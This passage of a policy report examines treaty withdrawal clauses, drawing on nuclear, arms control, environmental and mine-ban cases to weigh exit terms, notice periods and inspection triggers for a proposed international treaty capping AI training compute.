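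A democracy negotiating an AI cap with an autocratic rival would face the same conflict between wanting the rival bound for a long time and wanting its own future governments free to leave. But in investment treaties the country exporting capital largely sets the terms, whereas neither the United States nor China could dictate an exit clause to the other. Misjudging a partner would also do more harm than in an investment dispute, where the usual penalty is money.

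### Do exit terms affect who joins?

Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, found that states were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, although few such agreements exist. If exit is insurance, one might expect the opposite, that states prefer treaties they can leave quickly. The study covered 619 agreements and the states that signed them, mainly between 2004 and 2014. It used a statistical method for networks that change over time, since one state's decision to sign may depend on others' decisions and on its own earlier ones.

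Peacock and colleagues test an explanation based on free-riding. A state that cuts its pollution gains little if its neighbours can abandon the treaty at short notice. A long notice period protects the state against this, and that protection may be worth more to it than being able to leave quickly.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants a long notice period in an AI treaty, but having to wait longer to leave could do a state more harm under an AI treaty than under an environmental one. Peacock and colleagues observe that an environmental treaty with 24 months' notice is not much more burdensome to sign than one with 12. An extra year under a compute cap, while an outsider trained larger models, could put a state at a serious disadvantage. The main analysis also counts signatures, and signing alone does not bind a state to most treaties.

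States were also more likely to sign an agreement with a given type of withdrawal clause the more often they had signed that type before. Peacock and colleagues suggest this is because the same officials advise on many treaties. Those officials may favor a familiar clause even when a better one is available, because approving it vindicates their earlier advice and because people tend to like what they have seen before. If arms control lawyers drafted an AI treaty, they might choose the supreme-interests clause, with its short notice period, out of habit alone.

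### What happens after a state leaves

An exit clause lets a state leave a treaty lawfully, but leaving still has consequences. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counts 74,255 ratifications of multilateral treaties in the UN's treaty series between 1945 and 2010, and 572 unilateral exits, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications. Because one exit makes others more likely, Schmidt studied only the first exit from each treaty, which left 222 cases.

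Schmidt compared treaty members with non-members before and after each exit. Over the next seven years, members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the state that had left. Non-members did not react in a similar way. Withdrawals are public, so if leaving gave a state a general reputation for unreliability, non-members should have become warier too. Schmidt concludes that leaving damages a state's relations with the treaty's other members.

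A rival explanation is that a government may already have been drifting away from those partners when it left. Schmidt reasons that cooperation would then usually decline before the state announced its withdrawal. A case study of France supports the idea that the exit itself does harm. When France left NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces in 1966, the other members were angry and tried to punish it, even though they had known of its intentions.

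Prominent exits did more damage than obscure ones. The effect spread to agreements on other subjects only when the abandoned treaty concerned security or economics. An exit from an AI cap would be prominent and would concern both, so the damage would probably be above average. It might still be far too small to deter a government from leaving. A government that believed it could gain a decisive military or economic lead would be unlikely to stay for the sake of a few more treaties over seven years.

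On average, a member's withdrawal did not raise an international organisation's risk of death, and even the departure of several members had no strong association with that risk. These findings come from *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), which followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, with an extension to 2020. The study used survival analysis, which estimates how particular events change the risk of death over time.

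It did matter who left. Organisations were more likely to cease to exist after a founding member left, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute to lost leadership and legitimacy. To their surprise, organisations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful state left. Their case studies suggest that such a departure can prompt reforms or unite the remaining members, and that the powerful state sometimes rejoins.

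The study's test for survival is easy to pass, however. It counts an organisation as surviving unless its membership falls below three, it holds no full meeting for ten consecutive years, or it dissolves its secretariat. The League of Nations still had 23 members, down from a peak of 58, when it was wound up in 1946, long after it had failed to prevent a world war. An AI agency could lose the United States or China, keep meeting every year and still count as surviving, even though its cap no longer held back the most capable developers. The study's definition would not cover a treaty between only those two countries.

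### When one departure defeats the purpose

Most of this evidence includes few security treaties. The signature study covers environmental agreements, and the commitment study covers investment. Koremenos and Nau's random sample included security treaties, but more than half of them had no exit clause, so those treaties could not be used to compare notice periods.

States also choose the clauses they later use, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A government that already suspects it will want to leave has reason to insist on an easy exit. Treaties with easy exits could then lose more members even if the wording influenced no one's decision. The bias can also run the other way. Negotiators who expect a treaty to be fragile may write in a long notice period, and if the treaty later collapses, long notice will look like a bad idea. Statistical corrections such as Huikuri and Shim's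 adjust for whether a treaty came into being, but they cannot fully account for what the negotiators expected of one another.

The largest gap is that almost none of these cases involve a single exit that could defeat a treaty's whole purpose. When one country leaves a fisheries agreement, the rest can usually still protect some of the fish, and ending an investment treaty costs the partner country's companies some protection. But if a leading AI power left a compute cap and trained the model that the cap was meant to prevent, the other members' restraint would no longer achieve its purpose.

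Richardson and Stähler's model comes closest to an AI treaty, because exit by either country ends the agreement. But in the model, both countries then return to where they would have been without an agreement. The remaining members of an AI treaty could end up worse off than if they had never signed, because they held back while the departing state prepared. Adding that loss to the model would lead the countries to choose an even shallower agreement, unless something slowed the departing state down.

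A notice period is the obvious way to slow withdrawal. A long one would take little protection away from a government that mainly fears being bound for decades, since it could still leave eventually. But if a government wants the right to withdraw in case an outsider makes a sudden advance, a long notice period would remove nearly all the protection that right provides.

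## Do stated reasons and notice to the Security Council restrain a departing state?

Most arms control treaties require a departing state to explain its decision, and some also require it to notify the UN Security Council. In *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, Ahlström examined the first two governments to leave under such clauses, the United States (the ABM Treaty, 2002) and North Korea (the NPT, 2003). Neither government gave persuasive reasons, and the requirement to give them did not moderate either one. When Ahlström wrote, neither had suffered any consequences.

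Two cases are thin evidence, and the sample is biased because a government that considered the clause and decided to stay would have filed no notice to study. But North Korea is the only state that has ever used the NPT's exit clause, and it tested nearly every part of the clause.

### What the state decides for itself

Joyner (2012) argues in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* that the words "if it decides" come before all the other conditions in Article X, the NPT's exit clause, so the departing state judges whether the events were extraordinary, whether they concerned nuclear weapons and how much harm they did. The notice, too, need only list events that the state itself "regards as" having jeopardized its interests. On this reading, other parties and the Security Council may criticise the decision but cannot overrule it. The US government conceded much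 of this in a 2007 working paper quoted by Joyner, acknowledging that the treaty gives nobody the power to stop a withdrawal whose reasons are "frivolous or improper".

Bunn and Timerbaev give the remaining words more weight and call the clause a fairly high standard. They infer that because a departing state must send its reasons to others, those others may judge the reasons. "Extraordinary" would then exclude anything routine. Mohammed Bedjaoui, a former president of the International Court of Justice, made a similar point about "events" in a 2008 talk that Joyner cites. North Korea could not rely on the unfinished Korean War or the American nuclear arsenal, because both already existed when it joined the treaty in 1985.

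Under Bedjaoui's argument, a rival's long-standing lead in chips would not count as an event under an AI treaty. It is hard to say whether an outsider's steady progress of a few per cent each month would ever become one.

The opposite view is that a government may leave for any reason it likes. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, came close to this in 1963 when he told senators that under the test ban's clause the United States need "answer to no tribunal". Schwelb (1964), in *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law*, agreed with Rusk about the exit clause, since the treaty provided for no outside ruling on it. But Cohn (1989), in *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, quotes Schwelb's argument that the parties cannot have intended to replace the duty to keep treaties with "the anarchic idea" of an unfettered right to leave. The state interprets the clause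 for itself, but it must do so in good faith.

Joyner accepts the same limit and describes it as a duty to be sincere and avoid pretexts. A government may therefore be wrong about a danger but may not invent one. Suppose a member of an AI treaty blamed its exit on a foreign model, and leaked papers later showed that it had decided a year earlier to leave so it could help its own companies. That would be bad faith, even if the foreign model was real and alarming.

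Someone would have to rule on whether a state had withdrawn in good faith. In 2008 the International Court of Justice ruled on a comparable clause, in a case Djibouti brought against France for refusing a request for legal assistance. The treaty let France refuse if it considered that helping would harm its essential interests. The judges held that good faith limits even such wide discretion, and found that France had stayed within the limit. They also found that France had broken a separate duty to give reasons, but the only remedy was the finding itself. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so no court or tribunal could rule on whether either had left an AI treaty in good faith unless the treaty gave one that power.

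McLachlan's *The Assault on International Adjudication and the Limits of Withdrawal* argues that international law places checks on withdrawal generally, because leaving affects other states' interests. But it deals with states that quit international courts, which does not give them a weapon.

### North Korea leaves twice

North Korea did not admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material peacefully, until 1992. The inspectors soon concluded that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported. When they asked to see other sites nearby, North Korea refused, and the IAEA's board backed the inspectors. On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT.

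North Korea gave two reasons when it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993. It called "Team Spirit", a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea, a threat, and it said the inspectors were not impartial. It did not offer to let the inspectors back in during the three-month notice period.

Bunn and Timerbaev reject both of North Korea's reasons. Military exercises had taken place in South Korea many times, so this one was hardly extraordinary. It also had no nuclear element, since the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from the country in 1991. They also doubt that bias among inspectors would relate to the treaty's subject. This objection is weaker, because the NPT requires inspections. North Korea's main difficulty was explaining how a request to visit two more sites could jeopardize a country's supreme interests.

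The Security Council took two months to respond. China would not agree to any measure compelling North Korea to stay, so in Resolution 825 of 11 May the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider and to honour its obligations. China and Pakistan abstained. North Korea ignored the call but opened talks with the United States in New York. On 11 June, one day before the notice was due to take effect, it announced that it was suspending its withdrawal.

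The three-month notice period therefore helped, because the deadline gave both governments a reason to bargain, but the stated reasons and the Council contributed little. A second crisis followed in 1994, when President Clinton considered using force and former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang. Bunn and Timerbaev date this visit to 1993, which makes it look as if Carter rescued the treaty before the notice expired. The United States and North Korea then signed the Agreed Framework, which restrained North Korea's plutonium production for some years but apparently did not stop it from secretly working on uranium enrichment.

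On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It reasoned that 89 days of the notice period had passed in 1993 and only one remained. In its letter to the other parties, it complained that President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and was planning a pre-emptive strike. Bunn and Timerbaev observe that if North Korea was relying on its 1993 notice to avoid a new wait, it was also limited to the reasons it gave then.

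It is also doubtful that a state can suspend its notice of withdrawal and later count the days already served. The Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice before it takes effect, but has no provision for pausing one. If pausing were allowed, any government could serve all but one day of its notice during a calm period, pause it, and later withdraw with one day's notice. An AI treaty would then effectively have no notice period. Drafters could prevent this with one sentence providing that a notice lapses if the state revokes or suspends it, and that any later notice runs for the full period.

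The Council did nothing about North Korea's withdrawal in 2003. China and Russia wanted negotiations, and China would probably have vetoed an order. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, nearly four years after its second announcement of withdrawal. The Council responded to the test five days later by imposing sanctions in Resolution 1718.

Whether North Korea is still a party to the NPT remains unsettled. The Japanese lawyer Masahiko Asada, whose study Joyner follows, concludes that it left on 10 April 2003, three months after the second announcement. On this view, a state that gives defective notice breaches a procedural duty and might owe some reparation, but its withdrawal still takes effect. Asada compares this duty to the duty to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. States usually neglect to report, and nobody thinks that this makes their self-defence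 unlawful. Asada's view conflicts with the general rule Helfer gives, under which a state that skips a required step remains bound.

In a single 2006 resolution, the Security Council demanded that North Korea "retract its announcement" of withdrawal from the NPT, as if the withdrawal had not taken effect, and that it "return to" the treaty, as if it had. The NPT's members have never ruled on whether the withdrawal took effect. At a preparatory meeting in 2003, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate in personal custody. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* puts the membership at 191, including North Korea, while Finke puts it at 190.

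The ambiguity has let other governments keep calling North Korea's weapons illegal, but it has not made North Korea give them up. An AI treaty could at least avoid the argument over dates by specifying whether a faulty notice is void or still starts the notice period. The second rule seems safer for the other members, because they would know from the first announcement how long they had before the withdrawal took effect. A government that has said it is leaving is also unlikely to keep behaving as a member just because its notice was faulty.

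### What the Security Council can and cannot do

In 1968, before the NPT was finished, Brazil's delegate argued that the UN Charter had given the Security Council the task of keeping the peace, and that this task did not include taking part in "the mechanism of withdrawal" from a treaty. The Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, replied that the Council needed to hear the reasons directly from the departing state to do its job. Drawing on this exchange, Bunn and Timerbaev explain that the three months' notice would let Council members consult, find out more about the likely consequences and negotiate a resolution.

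Notice to the Council also requires a government to put its account of the facts on record, so others can later compare that account with the government's actions.

The Council's real power comes from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. If the Council finds a threat to the peace, it may impose sanctions or authorise force, and its decisions bind every UN member. Bunn and Timerbaev believe the Council could use this power to delay or prevent a withdrawal. Joyner denies that it can declare a withdrawal ineffective. This disagreement matters less in practice because the Council can let a state leave a treaty and then impose the same duties on it under the Charter. It did roughly that in 2006, when it ordered North Korea to act in accordance with the obligations of NPT members, whatever its legal status under the treaty.

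A Security Council order under Chapter VII of the UN Charter needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The Charter requires a state to abstain when the Council votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which that state is a party, but not when it votes on Chapter VII measures. A permanent member can therefore veto measures against itself.

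Notice to the Security Council would do almost nothing to restrain the United States or China, the states whose departure from an AI treaty would do the most damage, because both hold vetoes. North Korea was poor and isolated in 1993, yet one permanent member's protection was enough to keep the Council from going beyond a request. A permanent member leaving an AI cap could block stronger measures with its own veto.

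Notice to the Security Council would still have some use. The Council could act against a smaller treaty member that hosted large data centres, provided that no permanent member vetoed action. Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has also held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto, so a departing permanent member that used its veto would have to defend itself before the other UN members. But the Assembly can only recommend measures. Japan might also be reluctant to join a treaty under which it could face sanctions for leaving while China, with its veto, could not.

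### Proposals to tighten Article X

An amendment to the NPT needs a majority of all its parties, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board, and it binds only the states that ratify it. Reformers have therefore mostly tried to get governments to agree on how they would respond to a withdrawal notice, rather than to change the text.

North Korea's exit produced a cluster of such proposals around the NPT review conference of 2005, which Bunn and Timerbaev collect:

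- A panel of former leaders and officials appointed by the UN Secretary-General recommended that any notice should trigger an immediate check on whether the state had been complying.
- The United States wanted the Security Council to meet promptly after a notice. It also wanted the conference to confirm that a state stays accountable for earlier violations.
- The European Union proposed that nuclear facilities built for peaceful purposes should stay under inspection after a withdrawal, and that the departing state should stop using anything it had acquired from abroad.
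- Japan urged supplier countries to secure a right to take back what they had sold.

Bunn and Timerbaev endorse continued inspections even when a withdrawal does not threaten the peace. They argue that a state that acquired its facilities by promising to use them peacefully should not escape that promise by leaving. They also want the Council to consider, each time the other parties fail to persuade a state to stay, whether its departure threatens the peace. They ask the Council and the IAEA to state the consequences in advance.

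In Resolution 1887, adopted unanimously in September 2009, the Security Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT "without delay", including the events that the state cites. It affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged suppliers to export only on condition that they can demand the goods back if the buyer ends its inspection agreement. The Council did not say what it would do about a withdrawal, and the permanent members kept their vetoes. No state has given notice since, so the undertaking is untested.

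There are several objections to going further. At the 2005 conference the United States described withdrawal as a sovereign right, which Bunn and Timerbaev consider inconsistent with its position when negotiating the treaty. Russia supported political measures but opposed any revision of the treaty's provisions. Many non-aligned states dislike new duties that would in practice fall on countries without nuclear weapons while the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons. And if Joyner's reading of "if it decides" is right, a conference cannot give the Council the power to decide whether a state may withdraw just by issuing a statement.

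That last objection is a good argument against any proposal to give the Council a say in whether a state may leave. It has little force against a prompt meeting, an immediate inspection or a supplier's contract, because none of these prevents the state from leaving. Reformers of the NPT have had to work around a text in force since 1970, but negotiators of an AI treaty could write the same duties into the exit clause from the start.

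Article X has not changed in the meantime. The United Nations listed measures to address withdrawal among the issues for the 2026 review conference. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The drafters also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme, apparently because Russia objected. Withdrawal is not among the disputes that Flatoff and Kimball describe. The next review conference is in 2031.

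### Iran's threats to leave

Iran may test Article X before then. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a memorandum on ending the war, signed in June, had not led to a final agreement by September, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). That month Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that whether Iran left the NPT would depend on what the United States did. PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported a bill to withdraw. By November Rezaei had said that Iran could leave if the fighting resumed, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026).

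As of 23 November, Iran had not decided whether to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A foreign ministry spokesman said that Iran was still a party and committed to its obligations, the Russian news site Vesti reported (Мамаев (2026), in *Иран пока не решил, выходить ли из Договора о нераспространении ядерного оружия*).

Iran would have little trouble satisfying the wording of the clause. Nuclear-armed states recently attacked its inspected nuclear facilities, an unusual event plainly connected with the treaty's subject. Its reasons would be much stronger than North Korea's were. It would give notice to the Security Council, where the United States, one of the attackers, has a veto.

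The potential harm from announcing a departure seems to hold Iran back. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said in September that the country would not leave, citing instructions from more senior officials. The Egyptian newspaper Veto (فيتو) also reported, in *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), his view that Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon, and that merely announcing a withdrawal or debating it in parliament could harm the country.

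This is one legislator's opinion, but the reasoning would apply to any treaty with a notice period. Giving notice lets rivals know when to act. If they might respond with sanctions or air strikes, a government that has decided to leave is safest building first and giving notice afterwards. A duty to warn the Security Council can therefore push states toward secret violation instead of open withdrawal. Under an AI cap, that temptation would depend on how likely inspectors were to detect a hidden training run.

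### Grounds for leaving an AI treaty

Finke recommends the traditional formula for an AI agreement, but would leave out the exit clause if no outsider could catch up with the members. In a comparison of ways to relax or end an agreement, Finke rates the extraordinary-events clause high on preserving sovereignty but low on verifiability and on how accurately it tracks the danger from AI.

The low scores seem right. "Extraordinary events related to frontier AI" might cover a foreign breakthrough, a cyberattack, a lost contract or a recession that a government blamed on the cap. AI affects so much of the economy and the armed forces that the words "related to the subject matter" would exclude even less than they do in a nuclear treaty. Negotiators could agree on the formula quickly, since they have used it for sixty years, but they should not expect it to do more than oblige the departing state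 to give some public explanation for leaving.

A closed list would name the permitted grounds for withdrawal, such as a serious violation by another member or a training run above the cap by a non-member. Other governments could then check a departing state's claim against the list. But a list written in 2027 could miss dangers that matter in 2030. If it counted only computation, it would not cover a non-member that found a much more efficient way to train. A government facing an unlisted danger would have to break the treaty to respond, or would stretch one of the listed grounds to fit. And if the clause still began with "if it decides", the departing state would still judge whether the listed event had happened.

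A finding by the treaty's own inspection body would take that judgement away from the departing state. The body would report when an outsider was nearing the forbidden capability, and the report would open the exit. It would need a measurable test, and the outsider's stock of chips is the obvious one. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The time for a run at the cap is then

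time = 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds

The training run would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips and about nine and a half months on 10,000. If the treaty defined "nearing" as being able to finish such a run within six months, a state with at least roughly 16,000 chips would meet the definition.

Counting those chips would be the hard part because outsiders have not agreed to inspections. The body would depend on sales records, satellite images, electricity use and intelligence from members, some of which might want grounds to withdraw. A chip count would also understate the threat if the outsider had better algorithms. The finding could come too late, or a divided governing board could block it. A government that disliked the finding might accuse the body of bias, as North Korea did with inspectors in 1993.

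Drafters could reduce these risks by having the inspection body decide whether the outsider had crossed the line, and letting each member decide whether that jeopardized its supreme interests. A World Trade Organization panel read a security exception this way in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. The panel itself decided whether there was an emergency in international relations, but gave Russia wide discretion, limited by good faith, over its essential security interests.

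A treaty could also let a member leave quickly after inspectors find that an outsider is close, and more slowly for any other reason. If such a finding were the only way out, a government that was sure the inspectors had missed something could not leave, and would probably cheat. With both routes, any member could still leave, and the others would lose their warning time only when an outsider really was close.

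Under any of these designs, the duty to explain a withdrawal could force a state to reveal sensitive information, which is less of a problem for nuclear treaties. A nuclear test is hard to hide, so a government that cites one reveals little. The event behind an AI withdrawal might be a secret discovery about how to train a more capable model, and a notice that described it would help others copy it. The treaty could allow the state to publish a summary and give the details to inspectors in a confidential annex.

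### Who should receive the notice

Who receives the notice matters most in the first days after an announcement, when the other members need to learn what the departing state has already built. The Security Council has no AI inspectors or expertise, while the treaty's own governing body would already have the inspection reports. The treaty's rules could require that body to meet within days and order an immediate inspection, as the UN panel proposed for the NPT, and could bar the departing state from voting. The founders could also agree that no member has a veto, although the United States and China might insist on having vetoes there too.

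A treaty body can bind only its members. It could withhold shared research from a departing state or ask members to stop selling that state chips, but only the Security Council could require a chip-exporting country that had never joined the treaty to stop as well.

A small council of leading AI states would be even faster and could discuss intelligence that no government would share with a hundred others. Its members would also be the ones able to respond, because they would have the chips. But the departing state would probably be one of them. If the United States left a council of five, the remaining four might include only one serious competitor, and consultation would become a private negotiation between the United States and China. Smaller members would learn the outcome afterwards, with less time to prepare and little reason to trust it.

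A departing state can easily send the same letter to several recipients, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires. Under an AI treaty, the governing body should have the duty to act, because it could inspect immediately and could be designed so that no veto blocks it. The Security Council should also receive a copy so that it can act when its permanent members agree. A leaders' group could meet at the same time, as long as its talks did not delay the inspection or the notice to everyone else.

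## What do states do between giving notice and leaving?

Most departing governments have used the waiting period to prepare for what they would do after leaving. The treaty still bound them, but drawing up plans, clearing a building site or finding a manufacturer seldom violated it. The table gives the dates for the main cases and the first notable step each government took, or planned to take, after leaving.

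| Withdrawal | Notice given | Took effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | 29 December 1934 | 31 December 1936 | Began building an oversized battleship in November 1937 |
| United States, ABM Treaty | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Broke ground for missile silos two days later |
| United States, INF Treaty | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Tested a ground-launched missile 16 days later |
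| United States, Paris Agreement (first exit) | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | Rejoined after 107 days |
| United States, Paris Agreement (second exit) | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | Remains outside |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, mine ban | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Lithuania planned talks on buying or making mines |
| Finland, mine ban | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Plans production from 2028 |
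| Poland, mine ban | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Planned production in Poland |

### Ships, silos and missiles

Japan gave notice two days before the last date on which it could end the Washington Naval Treaty in 1936. It did not have to give a reason, but its complaint was well known. The treaty limited Japan's battleship fleet to three-fifths the size of the American or British one, and Japan wanted the same limit for all three countries.

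In October 1934, before Japan gave notice, its naval staff asked for designs for a battleship with 18-inch guns. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns but did not restrict design work, so the designers could work for two years without breaking it. The shipyard at Kure laid the keel of the *Yamato* ten months after the treaty ended. The ship entered service in December 1941, seven years after the notice.

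The other powers first used the time to negotiate. The conference that the treaty required opened in London in December 1935, just inside the one-year limit, and Japan walked out five weeks later. Britain, France and the United States then signed a weaker treaty. It limited new battleships to 14-inch guns but allowed 16-inch guns if Japan or Italy refused the lower limit, and Japan refused. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the old limits ended. Two years' notice didn't change Japan's mind, but it gave the other powers time to prepare, and the slow pace of shipbuilding gave them several more years.

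Penney (2002), in *Is that Legal?*, sets out the Bush administration's case for leaving the ABM Treaty: the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the United States wanted a defence against accidental launches and attacks by small hostile states. Penney accepts that six months' notice technically met the treaty's terms, but thinks amending the treaty with Russia would be better policy.

This treaty restricted preparation more tightly than the naval one had. It banned developing, testing or deploying sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based defences. In October 2001 the Pentagon postponed several tests that might have violated it. Preparing for construction was easier. Crews began clearing a site at Fort Greely, Alaska, in the summer of 2001, months before the notice, and contractors started on the silos two days after the treaty ended.

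Russia called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but did little to prevent it. During the notice period the two governments completed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, according to Johnson's *Sealing Pandora's Box*. President Bush had announced American cuts of that size a month before giving notice, so the notice probably contributed little to the agreement. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force.

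A government can also gain freedom by reinterpreting a treaty instead of leaving it. In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a "broad" interpretation of the ABM Treaty that would have let it test space-based defences. Penney recounts that Congress, the Soviet Union and America's NATO allies all objected. Under a compute cap, a state waiting out its notice might similarly split a large training run into several smaller ones and argue that each was a separate run below the cap.

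In the INF case, the notice period barely restrained the departing state. The United States gave notice because of a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, which it said exceeded the treaty's range limit. It offered to stay if Russia destroyed the missiles, but Russia denied any violation. The United States suspended its own obligations on the day it gave notice, and Russia responded by doing the same. In March the Pentagon said it would start making components for ground-launched missiles, and acknowledged that this work would have been inconsistent with the treaty before the suspension.

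During the six-month notice period, NATO's defence ministers discussed exercises and better air and missile defences. On 18 August 2019, the United States fired a ground-launched Tomahawk from an island off California. It could do this just sixteen days after leaving the treaty because its navy already had the missile and a suitable launcher. A state that left a compute cap with its chips already installed could similarly exceed the cap soon after leaving.

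### An election during the notice period

Before giving notice of its first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the United States had already stopped working towards its emissions target in 2017. This did not breach the agreement because the target was not legally binding. The United States sent its notice on the first day that the lock-in period allowed. The agreement does not require a reason for leaving, but Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited an unfair economic burden on American workers and businesses.

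No other member followed the United States in withdrawing. The withdrawal took effect the day after the presidential election that Joe Biden won. Biden applied to rejoin on the day he took office, and the United States became a party again on 19 February 2021.

If the notice period had been fifteen months instead of twelve, Biden could have revoked the notice before the United States left. But that depended on when the notice was given, as the second exit shows. President Trump ordered that exit on the first day of his new term. The three-year lock-in had already expired, even if it restarted when the United States rejoined in 2021. The UN received the notice a week after the order, so the twelve months ended with three years of his term left.

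A notice period can outlast a government only if that government gives notice late in its term. The Paris Agreement's lock-in forced the first Trump administration to do that, but it no longer applied to the second. A late reversal would also help less under an AI treaty. The United States could return to the Paris Agreement after 107 days with little lasting harm, but that is nearly long enough for a four-month training run. If the United States trained a model while outside a compute cap, the other members would still know the model existed after a new president rejoined.

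### Five exits from the mine ban

The five states that left the Ottawa Convention gave notice within eight weeks of one another, according to the United Nations' treaty record, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*. None of them was in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ended, so the convention's bar on withdrawing during a conflict did not delay any exit. Poland left last, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

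The five governments took different views of their duty to explain their reasons in full. In a letter of several paragraphs, reproduced in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), Estonia blames Russia's war on Ukraine, argues that mines could slow an invading force, and promises to keep to the laws of war. Finland's explanation, in the United Nations' *Finland* (2025), is a single paragraph that does not mention Russia. Finland refers to a "deteriorated security policy situation" and says that withdrawal will let it bring back anti-personnel mines. Nobody appears to have challenged Finland's explanation as incomplete.

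Finland, Lithuania and Poland all planned to make mines again, but they behaved differently while they waited to leave. LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reported that the Lithuanian defence ministry put off official talks on buying or making mines until the withdrawal took effect. The convention forbids members to develop, produce or acquire mines, or to help anyone else do so, and a signed contract could well have violated it.

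Poland was more open about its plans while it was still a party. Its deputy defence minister told Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint, that the government wanted "large quantities" of anti-personnel mines "as soon as possible" and hoped to begin production once the withdrawal was complete. Near the end of the notice period, the defence ministry had identified manufacturers and suppliers, according to Polskie Radio.

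One likely manufacturer, the state-owned company Belma, already made other kinds of mine. RBC-Ukraine (2025) reported that it made about 100,000 mines a year and would be able to make up to 1.2 million the following year. The convention does not cover anti-vehicle mines, so a member may lawfully enlarge a factory that makes them and later switch it to anti-personnel mines. Data centres would pose the same problem for a compute cap, since those that run permitted AI services could also be used to train a forbidden model.

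Finland has moved more slowly than it first planned. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Finland and Lithuania would start making mines in 2026. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Finland was preparing to produce a million. But the government expects to sign contracts only by late 2027 and begin production in 2028, according to *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026). Because Finland had to rebuild an industry, the other members have had about two years' more warning than the clause gave them.

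The remaining members of the Mine Ban Treaty did little with the notice period. At the annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025, Estonia (2025) defended its decision to leave and pointed out that it had followed the required procedure in full. The other members expressed "regret" in the final report and called the exits a setback. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that New Zealand, speaking for itself and for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, considered even that wording too weak. No government reversed its decision. The departing states were responding to Russia, which had never joined, so the members had little to offer them in exchange for staying.

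### Leaving before a war starts

The convention's armed-conflict rule may have hastened these exits. A policy brief from the Tallinn think tank ICDS (2026) argues that the five governments had seen that Ukraine could not legally leave while it was at war, and decided to leave while they still could. If Russia had attacked Estonia in the autumn of 2025, Estonia would have remained bound until the war ended, even though it had already given notice.

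Under such a rule, a government that sees a crisis coming is better off giving notice early, perhaps before it is sure it wants to leave. An attacker can also extend its victim's obligations by starting a war before the notice runs out. Both effects would be worse under an AI treaty. For example, the first threat of conflict over Taiwan could bring a rush of notices from governments that would otherwise have waited.

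The wartime hold may not have kept Ukraine from using mines either. UN News (2025) cites signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones. In late 2024, the Biden administration announced that it would supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines, which the convention prohibits its parties from acquiring.

### Suspending a treaty that has no suspension clause

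Ukraine first planned to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention, and its president signed a decree to do so in June 2025. In Ukrinform's *MFA explains Ukraine's decision to withdraw from Ottawa Convention*, the foreign ministry explained that Russia's mass use of mines gave it "an asymmetric advantage". But a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended, so in July Ukraine announced a suspension instead.

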